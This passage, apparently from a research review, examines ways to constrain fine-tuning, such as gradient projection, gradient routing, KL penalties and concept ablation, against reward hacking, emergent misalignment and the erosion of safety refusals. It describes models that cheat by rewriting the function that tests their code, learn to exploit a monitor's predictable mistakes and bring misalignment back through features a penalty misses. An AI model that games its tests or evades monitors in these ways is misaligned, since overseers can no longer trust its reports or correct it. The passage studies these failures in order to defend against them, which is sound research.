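*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests whether contrastive pairs can identify reward hacking. The author trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole. The model could pass without solving the problem by writing its own version of the function that tested its solution.

To find a hack direction, the author averaged the differences in the model's activations between cheating and honest solutions across 20 pairs. During training, the author used the direction to choose which updates went into a removable part of the model, a method called gradient routing. The author then removed that part and tested the model on 32 new problems.

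As a placebo, the author built another direction in the same way from pairs about vampires and werewolves.

| Direction used for routing | Solutions that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| No routing | 32.3 |
| Cheating versus honest solutions | 0.0 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.0 |
| Random | 9.4 |

The placebo worked perfectly because of how the author set up the training. To save time, the author added four ready-made cheating solutions to each batch for the first 30 steps, while the model wrote the other 28 or so solutions itself. A direction could therefore work just by distinguishing the added text from the model's own, without detecting cheating.

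Without the placebo, the result would have looked like good evidence for the hack direction, because it did better than a random one. Even that difference is uncertain, since the random direction's 9.4% is three solutions out of 32, and finding no cheating in 32 solutions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The random direction also lay outside the subspace that the trainable LoRA matrices could use, while the hack direction and the placebo lay inside it.

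The author then ran the training without the added solutions and saved the model when it had begun to both cheat and solve problems. The next test was how well different directions could pick out the cheating solutions among those the model had written. The score, F0.5, combines precision P, the share of flagged solutions that really cheat, with recall R, the share of cheating solutions that are flagged:

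F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

The score gives more weight to precision than to recall. A precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 give a score of 0.67, while swapping the two values gives 0.44. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Where the direction comes from | True labels | Pairs written by the model | Hand-written pairs | Vampires versus werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main activations | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
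| Weight gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Inputs to LoRA's matrix B | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Output of LoRA | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

No direction found without labels scored above 0.45. In the weight gradients, the placebo did better than the hand-written pairs about cheating. Even directions based on correctly labelled solutions scored at most 0.69, so part of the difficulty may be that no single direction separates cheating from honest solutions in this model.

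This is a small experiment with one model and one loophole. In both LoRA rows, pairs written by the model scored higher than true labels, which suggests that the scores are noisy.

The result is also less discouraging for projection than for gradient routing, because routing has to sort individual solutions, while projection acts on the average gradient over a batch. Suppose cheating solutions have, on average, a slightly larger component along some direction than honest ones, with wide variation between solutions. The direction would sort individual solutions badly, but much of the variation would cancel out in the batch average. Blocking the direction could therefore still remove learning that came mainly from the cheating solutions, though the experiment did not test this.

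The author also used the hack direction to set the starting values of two LoRA adapters, so that one would tend to learn cheating and the other honest solutions. Removing the first adapter after training reduced cheating from 52.9% to 19.5%. But when the author reversed the direction, the final rate was still about 22%, so most of the reduction did not depend on which way the direction pointed.

### Why deleting the video made the problem easier

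VETO avoided most of these difficulties because its developers could delete the video. Without the video, the model could use only the text to answer, so the developers could block the text directions without knowing which pattern in the wording the model had learned.

Few safety shortcuts have an input that researchers can delete in this way. In "How do I kill my neighbour?", the alarming word "kill" also conveys the purpose, so deleting it removes the purpose too. Researchers could instead shuffle the words, which would destroy the grammar but keep the vocabulary. But a model could still guess the purpose from the words "bomb", "build", "home" and "how", so blocking the directions that shuffled requests use would also block some learning about purpose. And if a model's refusals depend too heavily on the first few tokens of its answer, the request has no separate part to remove.

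Some shortcuts are easier to isolate. In the mathematics task that Deng and colleagues used, researchers could keep the identification number that leaks the answer and delete the problem. If all the harmful requests in a dataset used the same layout, researchers could keep the layout and replace the requests with unrelated text. In both cases, they need to know which part of the input a shortcut might use, but not exactly what the model learns from it.

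### Controls for a convincing test

Researchers who claim to have found a shortcut's direction should compare it with several placebo directions. The placebos should come from unrelated contrastive pairs, with the same number of examples, the same layers and the same rank, and they should be directions that training can change. A direction that is no better than the placebos at blocking the shortcut would still beat all 20 of them about 5% of the time. Beating a single placebo is much weaker evidence, and random directions are too easy to beat.

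The examples used to find a shortcut's direction should differ as little as possible except in whether they take the shortcut. The same model should write both the cheating and the honest solutions, and researchers should compare safety gradients with gradients for harmless answers of the same length. They should then test on different data whether blocking the direction makes refusals depend less on a request's wording but no less on the request's purpose.

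To test whether a method can find unknown shortcuts, one group of researchers could plant a shortcut in safety training data, for example by making every harmful request mention a city. A second group would choose which directions to block without knowing about the cities. The first group would check whether the trained model still reacted to city names. They could also plant a second, weaker shortcut, such as a particular punctuation mark, to see whether blocking the first made the model rely more on the second.

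## Whether the constraint holds over a long training run

Projection's guarantee holds only for a single small step. Safety fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps or more, and the model gradually moves away from the point where researchers computed the blocked directions.

### How a harmless step can do damage

Suppose the loss on an ability that trainers want to protect depends on two weights, x and y:

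L = x + 50y²

The gradient is (1, 100y), which is (1, 0) at the origin, so projection blocks movement along x and allows movement along y. A step of 0.1 along y is at right angles to the gradient, so to first order it leaves the loss unchanged. But the loss curves steeply upwards in that direction, so the step raises it by 50 × 0.1² = 0.5.

The step also turns the gradient from (1, 0) to (1, 10). The stored direction accounts for only 1% of the new gradient's squared length, so it is stale. If training keeps using it, a second step of 0.1 along y raises the loss by another 1.5. With a recomputed direction, projection would remove nearly all of the second step's movement along y, and the loss would rise by 0.00005.

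Smaller steps reduce the total error if training recomputes the stored direction after each one. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps then roughly halves the error. If the direction stays fixed, smaller steps don't help, since ten steps of 0.01 along y end at the same point as one step of 0.1.

### How curvature could steer training

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) turns this into a general objection. It argues that when developers fine-tune a safe model for another purpose, keeping updates at right angles to safety-critical directions offers "false reassurance". The curvature of the new task's loss matters most here, because it changes where training goes next.

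The paper measures sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, F. If the parameters change by a small amount Δθ, the KL divergence between the model's old and new outputs is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small change affects the outputs most. For safety, the top d of them span the sensitive subspace, and P is the projection onto it. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

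1. **Low-rank sensitivity:** the top d eigenvalues are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality:** the part of the fine-tuning gradient g inside the sensitive subspace has a length of at most ε.
3. **Curvature coupling:** the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace as the model moves. Formally, ‖F^½P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

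After a short training time t (the step size times the number of steps), the model has moved by approximately

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g

The first term stays almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace. The second term enters it and grows with t². The loss of safety grows with the square of the distance moved inside the subspace, so the loss grows with t⁴. Under this quartic scaling law, training for twice as long causes 16 times the loss, which could explain why safety sometimes seems stable and then collapses.

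For example, suppose the loss of safety is 50y² and the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. At the origin the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first increases x and doesn't change y. But once x is positive, training also increases y. After time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the loss of safety is about 12.5t⁴. It is about 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2.

The theorem covers ordinary training that starts at right angles to the sensitive subspace, not a run that projects every gradient. In the example, removing the y component at each step keeps y at exactly 0. More generally, if projection removes the part of each plain gradient step that lies in a fixed subspace, the steps can never add up to movement inside it. VETO's results fit this, because the shortcut returned when the researchers projected only at the start.

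If a run uses projection at every step, the remaining concern is that the sensitive subspace may rotate. The paper's appendix allows for this rotation, but only in training without projection. Its result also holds only if the curvature coupling outweighs the rotation.

The proof of the quartic law also has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage contains an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t, so the bound does not guarantee any damage. The law may still be true in many cases, as it is in the example, where the loss of safety has no cubic term. The theorem also assumes infinitely small steps, smooth losses and a model whose safety behaviour is ideal at the start, although the appendix relaxes the last assumption.

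### How well the theory fits real models

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* tests parts of the theory experimentally. It estimates F from 100 safe answers and finds that the eigenvalues fall off steeply, as the first condition requires. Some of this drop is automatic, because 100 examples can produce at most 100 eigenvalues above zero. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the largest direction accounted for an average of 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions.

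In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how much of each weight change lay in the sensitive directions. They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives some of the average ratings.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
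|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| School mathematics | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the overlap with sensitive directions was generally higher for the datasets they expected to be dangerous, with one exception. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. Llama was no more harmful after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics, so fine-tuning does not always cause collapse. The researchers did not measure curvature coupling because it required too much computation, and they did not test whether the damage grows with t⁴.

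Guo and colleagues give better evidence that safety can erode even if the fine-tuning gradient starts at a right angle to the safety gradient. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, harmful requests succeeded as much as 85.7% of the time, up from almost zero. Examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety did about as much damage as random examples or the most conflicting ones.

Guo and colleagues also found that sensitivity changed during training. In one part of the last layer, the largest eigenvalue of F rose 11.2-fold for safety but only 1.2-fold for science questions. They argue that this makes refusal fragile, but the rise could partly be a consequence of the collapse, because they computed F from the gradients of refusals, which grow as refusals become less likely. LoRA and a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation reduced the early damage, but protected the model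 less as the training data grew.

### Guard models that lose their safety

Guard models screen requests before they reach another AI system. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* tests three of them after fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless instructions, with and without a remedy called FW-SSR. The table shows the percentage of 20 harmful prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | With FW-SSR |
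|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85 | 0 | 75 |
| WildGuard | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5 | 15 | 25 |

In Granite Guardian, the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.2 to zero. The model neither refused nor complied with any of the harmful prompts, so it may have stopped working altogether, not just lost its safety. The test looked for refusal phrases, which is a poor way to measure guard models because their main job is to classify requests. Under this test, 90% of LlamaGuard's answers before fine-tuning counted as neither refusal nor compliance, and LlamaGuard refused more often afterward.

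The results for WildGuard are more convincing because the researchers also tested it on four larger sets of harmful requests. Its failure rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, but was 3.6% with FW-SSR. WildGuard's activations moved much less than those of the other two models, but the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests still fell from 11.0 to 7.9. Limiting how far activations move may therefore not preserve the distinction between the two kinds of request.

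FW-SSR adds a penalty to the loss instead of projecting the update. Before training, it finds 32 directions in each selected layer that help separate harmful from harmless prompts. During training, it penalises any difference between the current and original activations along these directions. It re-estimates each direction's importance every 50 steps, and strengthens the whole penalty when the penalty's gradient conflicts with that of the new task. It computes the importance weights from squared activations, which do not measure the curvature of the loss, although the paper calls them curvature-aware.

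The directions stay fixed throughout a run of about 190 steps. The penalty can still work because it compares the model with its original version, so if early steps move the activations too far, later gradients move them back. Projecting each new gradient does not correct earlier changes in this way.

### Refreshing the blocked directions

Recomputing the directions addresses staleness. Sun and colleagues found that OGPSA must recompute them to protect factual accuracy even in a short run.

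There is further evidence from continual learning, where OGD never updates its stored gradients. *ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) tested OGD+, a variant that also saves some old examples and recomputes their gradients after each later task. Over 15 tasks, this reduced average forgetting from 4.2 to 1.1 percentage points on Permuted MNIST, and from 16.1 to 6.0 points on rotated digits. OGD+ also keeps the earlier gradients, so part of the improvement may come from blocking more directions.

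The directions can also turn slowly. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) compares the main directions of weight change in consecutive stretches of training, each about 2,000 steps long. The average cosine between them was about 0.8, so the old direction covered roughly 64% of the new one's squared length. These small turns added up to a large change over the whole run.

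Refreshing cannot undo earlier damage, because each refresh protects the model as it is at that moment. In the first example, the protected loss is 0.5 after one step, and the new direction only keeps it near 0.5.

Blocking a shortcut is even harder because taking it still lowers the training loss. If the blocked direction is out of date and no longer fully captures the shortcut, later gradients can keep pushing the model toward it. To update the direction, trainers would also need examples that show how the shortcut appears in the current model.

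### Momentum, Adam and accumulated changes

Even an up-to-date blocked direction may not constrain the actual update. Many optimisers use momentum, stepping along a running average of recent gradients. If the blocked directions stay fixed, an average of projected gradients remains at right angles to them. After a refresh, the average may still have a component along the new blocked directions. In the first example, the average could point along y, which is at right angles to the old blocked direction, (1, 0), but has a cosine of 0.995 with the new one, (1, 10). If each step keeps 90% of the old average, about a third of it is left after ten steps.

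Adam's rescaling can break the constraint even without a refresh, as the earlier example with the blocked diagonal showed. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and projecting the gradient doesn't prevent this.

Projecting the final step, after momentum and rescaling, removes these leaks. Researchers can also project the accumulated weight change, as VETO does after every step. With plain gradient steps and fixed directions, both methods give the same result as projecting the gradient. *OrthAlign* (2025), a method for training on several preferences in turn, equates the weight change with the projected gradient, but the two can differ with Adam.

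Projecting the gradients and projecting the weights also have different effects in LoRA, which usually starts with random numbers in matrix A and zeros in matrix B. Projecting only A's gradients leaves those random numbers in place, so the layer can learn to respond to blocked inputs as B's values move away from zero. Projecting A itself prevents this.

Projecting the accumulated change can also remove useful learning if the directions have changed. In the first example, the accumulated change is (0, 0.1). Removing its component along the new gradient leaves about (−0.01, 0.001). This brings the protected loss back to about −0.01 but undoes 99% of the movement along y that the new task needed. Projecting weights after each step therefore solves the optimiser problem, but researchers still have to work out which directions to block as the model changes.

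A correction after the optimiser step can account for the optimiser's scaling. Ordinary projection finds the closest allowed step, treating all weights alike. *ORACLE* (2026) instead measures closeness on the optimiser's scale, so the correction falls mainly on the weights to which the optimiser gives larger steps. In networks that solve two differential equations, this reduced the final error, while corrections based on ordinary distance were more likely to fail on held-out constraints. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for safety training.

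### Natural gradients and other uses of curvature

The natural gradient, F⁻¹g, takes shorter steps in directions where the model's outputs are more sensitive to parameter changes. If F is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, a gradient of (1, 1) becomes (0.01, 1). The natural gradient therefore seems a promising way to add curvature information to projection.

Yadav and colleagues combined natural gradients with OGD in a method called orthogonal natural gradient descent (ONG). It multiplies both the new gradient and the stored gradients by F⁻¹, then projects as OGD does. Average forgetting was much worse than with OGD, at 58.7 points versus 4.2 on Permuted MNIST and 28.7 versus 16.1 on rotated digits.

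A likely reason is that ONG keeps steps at right angles to the wrong vector. If an old output has the gradient (1, 1), a step must be at right angles to that gradient to keep the output fixed. With the same F as before, ONG stores (0.01, 1) instead, so it allows a step along (1, −0.01). The inner product of this step with the old gradient is 0.99, so the old output changes almost as much as it would without protection.

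Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) propose a different combination in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. They use F to define orthogonality, so two changes are orthogonal if their effects on the model's outputs do not overlap. Their method, FOPNG, was more accurate than OGD on four of five benchmarks but did poorly on Permuted MNIST. Training took 40% to 80% longer than with OGD, even on small image classifiers.

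However, the published formula for FOPNG does not quite enforce this condition. Suppose F is the identity matrix for the old tasks and twice the identity for the new one. Orthogonality under either matrix is then the same as ordinary orthogonality, so the update should have no component along a stored gradient. The formula reverses that component instead of removing it. FOPNG's results are therefore evidence that information about sensitivity can help, but not that exact orthogonality under F is the reason.

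Adam also rescales gradients, but it is a poor substitute for the natural gradient. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) reports that in one neural network, a measure of the gap between them grew from about 3 at the first step to about 1,000 by the end of training.

Another approach is to limit the damage directly. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, set a maximum KL divergence δ from the original model before fine-tuning. Near that model, the limit is approximately

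½ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ δ

and the best small step points along −F⁻¹g. If F has the value 100 for weight y, a limit of 0.005 lets y move by at most 0.01 on its own.

The limit addresses the second-order part of the objection because it includes the effect of curvature, which a right-angle constraint leaves out. The approximation still becomes less accurate as the model moves away from its starting point. In practice, Yuan and colleagues try training different sets of layers and measure the divergence from the original model, rather than computing the best direction.

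*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* uses second-order information to repair safety after training. It reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content, regardless of the fine-tuning method. If that is true in general, old measurements may remain useful for longer than the results of Guo and colleagues suggest.

### Exact constraints on a layer's inputs

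The objection about curvature applies to constraints on a loss, such as those in GEM and OGPSA, but much less to constraints on a layer's inputs, such as those in GPM, NSPO, GuardSpace and VETO. A layer's response is linear in its weights, so these constraints have no curvature and hold however much the weights change.

If training changes the network only in this way, every layer keeps receiving the same protected inputs, so the stored directions also stay valid. NSPO, unlike OGPSA, therefore doesn't need to refresh them.

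*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cites GuardSpace as an example of a defence that protects only at first. But GuardSpace applies its constraint throughout training, and the paper's theorem doesn't cover repeated projection or exact constraints on inputs.

The constraint can fail because it doesn't cover the part of each input that lies outside the stored subspace. If the subspace holds 95% of an input's energy, the part outside it still has about 22% of the input's length. The layer's response to that part can change in proportion to ΔW, even without curvature. The next layer then receives a slightly different input, which may lie further outside that layer's stored subspace. These errors can grow as training makes ΔW larger.

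The remaining 22% of the input may be enough for the model to learn a blocked shortcut. To produce the same response from that part as from the whole input, the layer would need a weight change about four and a half times as large, so the model could still learn the shortcut, but more slowly. Developers should therefore measure how much the model relies on the shortcut during a long run with projection, because weight changes with no component in the blocked subspace can still produce it.

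## Whether other training constraints work better

Besides projecting the parameter update, trainers can limit what a model learns by changing the loss, the activations or the training data, or by deleting some of the weights after training. Few studies have tested projection against these alternatives, and in the broadest comparison, a different method did best in each of the two experiments.

### A comparison of seven methods

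In July 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared ways of teaching a model something narrow without also spreading an unwanted trait. Each method could use a small set of alignment examples, which showed good behaviour but did not cover all the situations where the trait might appear. The seven methods were:

- Mixing adds the alignment examples to the training data, sometimes with extra weight.
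- A KL penalty keeps the model's output probabilities on the alignment examples close to those of the original model.
- A representation constraint does the same for the activations in each layer.
- Gradient projection makes the task gradient orthogonal to the gradients of the alignment examples.
- Safe LoRA projects the LoRA weight changes onto directions in which the aligned model differs from its base version. Trainers can apply it after training.
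- DPO trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers alongside the task.
- O-LoRA, the continual-learning method, learns the task and the alignment examples in separate LoRA additions that should not overlap.

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to give bad advice on medical questions but behave normally otherwise. The alignment data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

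The KL penalty and DPO achieved the best trade-offs between the two goals, ahead of projection. Safe LoRA did worst of the plotted methods, and O-LoRA did so badly that the researchers left it out. Mixing in the alignment examples made the model slightly less aligned on general questions. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model learned less of the medical task. Results varied little between runs.

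The second experiment was closer to the problem of shortcuts. The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The answer was always correct, so the model could do well by agreeing without calculating anything. After training, it was better at arithmetic but also more likely to confirm false claims, even when it answered correctly if asked directly. In the alignment examples, the assistant corrected users who had named the wrong capital city.

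Here gradient projection had the best combination of arithmetic skill and resistance to false claims. The KL penalty and the representation constraint also looked promising. Safe LoRA again did poorly, perhaps because the difference between a base model and its aligned version represents refusal better than it represents disagreement with users. But even with six runs per method, the 95% confidence intervals were wide, so projection's lead could be due to chance.

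Azarbal and colleagues also tested only a simple form of projection. They projected the gradient before passing it to the optimiser, and the optimiser could have restored part of the removed component.

### Why a few good examples may not be enough

A model can behave well on the alignment examples and still misbehave elsewhere. Azarbal and colleagues showed this with an artificial task in which a Gemma model had to assign a colour to a point based on its position and an accompanying word. The words came from seven categories, such as foods, animals and positive emotions. The model learned the rule perfectly, including for new words.

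The researchers then reversed the colours for positive emotions only. After fine-tuning on this change, the model applied the reversal everywhere, and its accuracy on the other categories fell to zero. They tried to prevent this by adding one word from another category with its original colours. The model got that word right but still failed on most other words, even in the same category. Adding five words from a category worked better and sometimes helped other categories too. Negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the words with reversed colours, were the hardest to protect.

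Projection has the same weakness. A few corrections about capital cities may not protect a model's willingness to disagree about arithmetic.

The KL penalty used the same alignment examples as mixing but gave much better results. One of the researchers suggested that this was because the answers in those examples came from another source. Mixing would teach the model that source's style, whereas the KL penalty would keep it close to its own earlier behaviour.

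Suppose the original model starts an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "Certainly" 40% of the time, and the alignment example starts with "Certainly". The gradient with respect to each word's raw score is the word's current probability minus its target probability. Ordinary training has targets of 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "Certainly", so the gradients are 0.6 and −0.6, and training pushes the model toward "Certainly" even though its original preference was harmless. The KL penalty uses the original probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, as targets, so its gradient is zero until the model's probabilities move away from them.

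Projection also depends on where the reference gradient comes from. If it comes from fixed answers, part of the blocked direction may reflect their style. If it comes from a KL penalty, there is no direction to block until the model starts to move away from its original behaviour.

### Using projection and a KL penalty together

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines gradient projection with a KL penalty to protect a safe model during fine-tuning on a user's data. It computes one gradient for the user's task and another for the KL penalty on 100 safety examples. If the two gradients conflict, it projects the task gradient, as A-GEM does. It then adds the KL gradient to the result, so each step also moves the model back towards its original behaviour on the safety examples.

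The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples of a sentiment classification task, after replacing between 5% and 25% of the examples with harmful answers. The table shows how often the resulting models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

| Method | Unsafe answers, 5% harmful data | Unsafe answers, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
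| Mixing in safety examples | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad outperformed mixing only at higher proportions of harmful data. This comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from projection. With 25% harmful data, the cosine between the task and safety gradients was −0.05, so projection removed about 0.25% of the task gradient's squared length. Such a small component could still matter if it pointed the same way at every step, but the KL penalty may account for most of the benefit.

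### Other defences against emergent misalignment

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares several alternatives to projection but does not test projection itself. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. As in the medical experiment above, a good defence had to prevent broad misalignment while letting the model learn the narrow behaviour.

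Two of the defences encourage the bad behaviour during training, so that training is less likely to change the model's weights to produce it. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction, here one telling the model that it is an evil assistant, and trainers remove it afterwards. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

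| Method | Misaligned general answers (%) | Incoherent general answers (%) | Misaligned answers in the trained domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Penalty on changed activations | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random harmless examples added | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
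| Selected harmless examples added | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

Adding selected examples gave the best balance. Kaczér and colleagues chose ordinary questions and answers, excluding refusals, to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. These examples added only 5% to the training data. The researchers did not need to know what the shortcut looked like inside the model, but they needed misaligned models from other domains to choose the examples.

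The KL penalty almost halved narrow learning. It prevented learning on an artificial algebra task that swapped the meanings of operators such as plus and minus, with accuracy staying at 0% or 1%, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, it did not impair learning on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew.

The penalty's effect depends on which data trainers apply it to. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training data, so it directly penalized any new answer to the training questions. Azarbal and colleagues applied it to separate alignment examples, which left the model freer to learn the task.

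### Removing a concept from the activations

Another approach is to stop the model from using an unwanted concept while it trains. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* introduces CAFT, which projects the concept's directions out of each activation. Later layers then receive no signal along those directions, so training cannot lower the loss through that signal. Gradient projection removes directions from the gradient instead, which leaves the concept active, and the model can still learn to use it through weight changes that the constraint allows.

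CAFT made misaligned answers about ten times less common after training on insecure code, without reducing performance on the code. It also helped on multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading pattern fitted every training example, raising accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some tests that reversed the pattern. This is impressive because the training data gave the model no reason to prefer the intended rule.

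The method does not need examples of the eventual failure, but someone has to find and recognise the unwanted concept in the activations, which takes a lot of manual work. The researchers could not separate two similar grammatical concepts. The model may also represent the same information in other directions or learn a different shortcut.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between projecting activations and projecting gradients. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The main differences in the activations formed a four-dimensional "persona" subspace. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, using different projections during training.

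| Projection during training | Broadly misaligned answers (%) | Adherence to the narrow task (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace, activations | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| Random subspace, activations | 27.5 | Not given |
| Persona subspace, weight gradients | 26.6 | 0.819 |

Gradient projection made almost no difference. The runs that used it trained fewer kinds of weight matrix than the others, but the comparable run without it also gave 26.7% misaligned answers. Activation projection eliminated broad misalignment, but it also eliminated the narrow behaviour of giving reckless advice in one field, perhaps because both are part of the same persona.

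Gradient projection can still sometimes prevent misalignment. GRASP largely did so with a direction taken from the weight changes of an earlier training run. Nadaf also found a small effect after blocking directions taken from the weight changes of misaligned models. The measured preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions, although the statistical evidence was borderline. The directions that represent a concept in the activations may differ from the directions in which training changes the weights to learn it.

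### Penalising a few internal features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, added a penalty for strengthening features linked to misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates activations into many features, only a few of which are usually active at once. The method has three steps:

1. Compare the original model with a misaligned version and find the features that changed most.
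2. Test which of these features cause misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when reversed in the misaligned one. The researchers kept 20.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, with a penalty whenever one of these features moves in the harmful direction.

For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is its current activation, z₀ is its activation in the original model and λ sets the penalty's strength. If the feature was originally 2 and rises to 5, the penalty is 9λ. If it falls to 1, there is no penalty. Projection, by contrast, blocks movement both ways along a direction.

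Across six domains of bad advice and insecure code, BLOCK-EM reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. The researchers had found 20 features using bad financial advice, and the same features worked in all six domains. Random features had little or no effect. BLOCK-EM also achieved a better trade-off than a KL penalty, inoculation prompting or steering, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not compare it with gradient projection.

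When training continued for several epochs, misalignment returned despite a strong penalty, even when the researchers froze every layer after the one they were monitoring. They searched that layer again and found new features that could cause misalignment. The model had apparently learned to produce the behaviour through features that the penalty did not cover. Gradient projection could fail in the same way if its list of directions is incomplete.

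### Putting unwanted learning in a removable part

Gradient routing, the method used in the vampire and werewolf experiment, directs unwanted learning into weights that trainers can delete. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to reward hacking with a method called GRAFT.

GRAFT adds two sets of trainable neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete. A detector checks each answer for cheating. If it finds any, training on that answer updates only the deletable neurons. Otherwise, it updates both sets. The detector does not affect the reward, so hiding cheating from it earns the model no extra reward. The researchers also trained the model with only the permanent neurons active, usually on a separate task without the loophole, so that it would still work after the deletion.

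Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that required it to return both a solution and the code that checked it. The model could cheat in three ways, but the detector recognised only one. When the researchers penalised detected cheating, the model stopped using that method but learned another, which it used on about 26% of the puzzles. With GRAFT, cheating fell to nearly zero after the researchers deleted GRAFT's extra neurons. When tested with no way to cheat, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than it had before training.

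The choice of which neurons to train mattered. When both sets learned from every answer, deleting one set left the model cheating about 22% of the time. This is stronger evidence for routing than the earlier experiment provided.

GRAFT still needs a detector that recognises some kind of cheating, and what the deletable neurons learn from those examples must generalise to kinds the detector misses. If the model starts to cheat on every problem, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the deleted neurons, and models trained with GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than models trained with penalties.

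As with projection, Adam's rescaling could interfere, so Ward and colleagues let Adam estimate the typical gradient size from gradients they had not rerouted.

### Penalising or filtering out detected cheating

Penalising or discarding answers that cheat is simpler, but both methods rely heavily on the detector. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the arithmetic puzzles, reward penalties, inoculation prompting and filtering the initial training data all reduced cheating to below 20%, but only penalties and filtering preserved performance on the real task. With filtering, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. These methods used the true reward or information about whether an answer was a cheat, which may explain why penalties worked better there than with Ward and colleagues' partial detector.

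Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested more realistic detectors on a programming task with a loophole. They penalised Qwen3-4B whenever a probe or another language model detected cheating, but the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

An artificial detector that made random mistakes was at least as effective as the realistic detectors, even when it was less accurate. At 90% accuracy, cheating earned about 0.8 points on average, because 90% of attempts earned only 0.5 and the rest earned 3.5, while trying to solve the problem earned about 1.25. The realistic detectors made predictable mistakes, which the model could learn to exploit. For example, cheating solutions more often came with an explanation after the code, which made the language-model detector less likely to detect them.

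Blocking a fixed set of directions avoids this problem, because no detector judges the model's answers during training.

### Penalising large gradients

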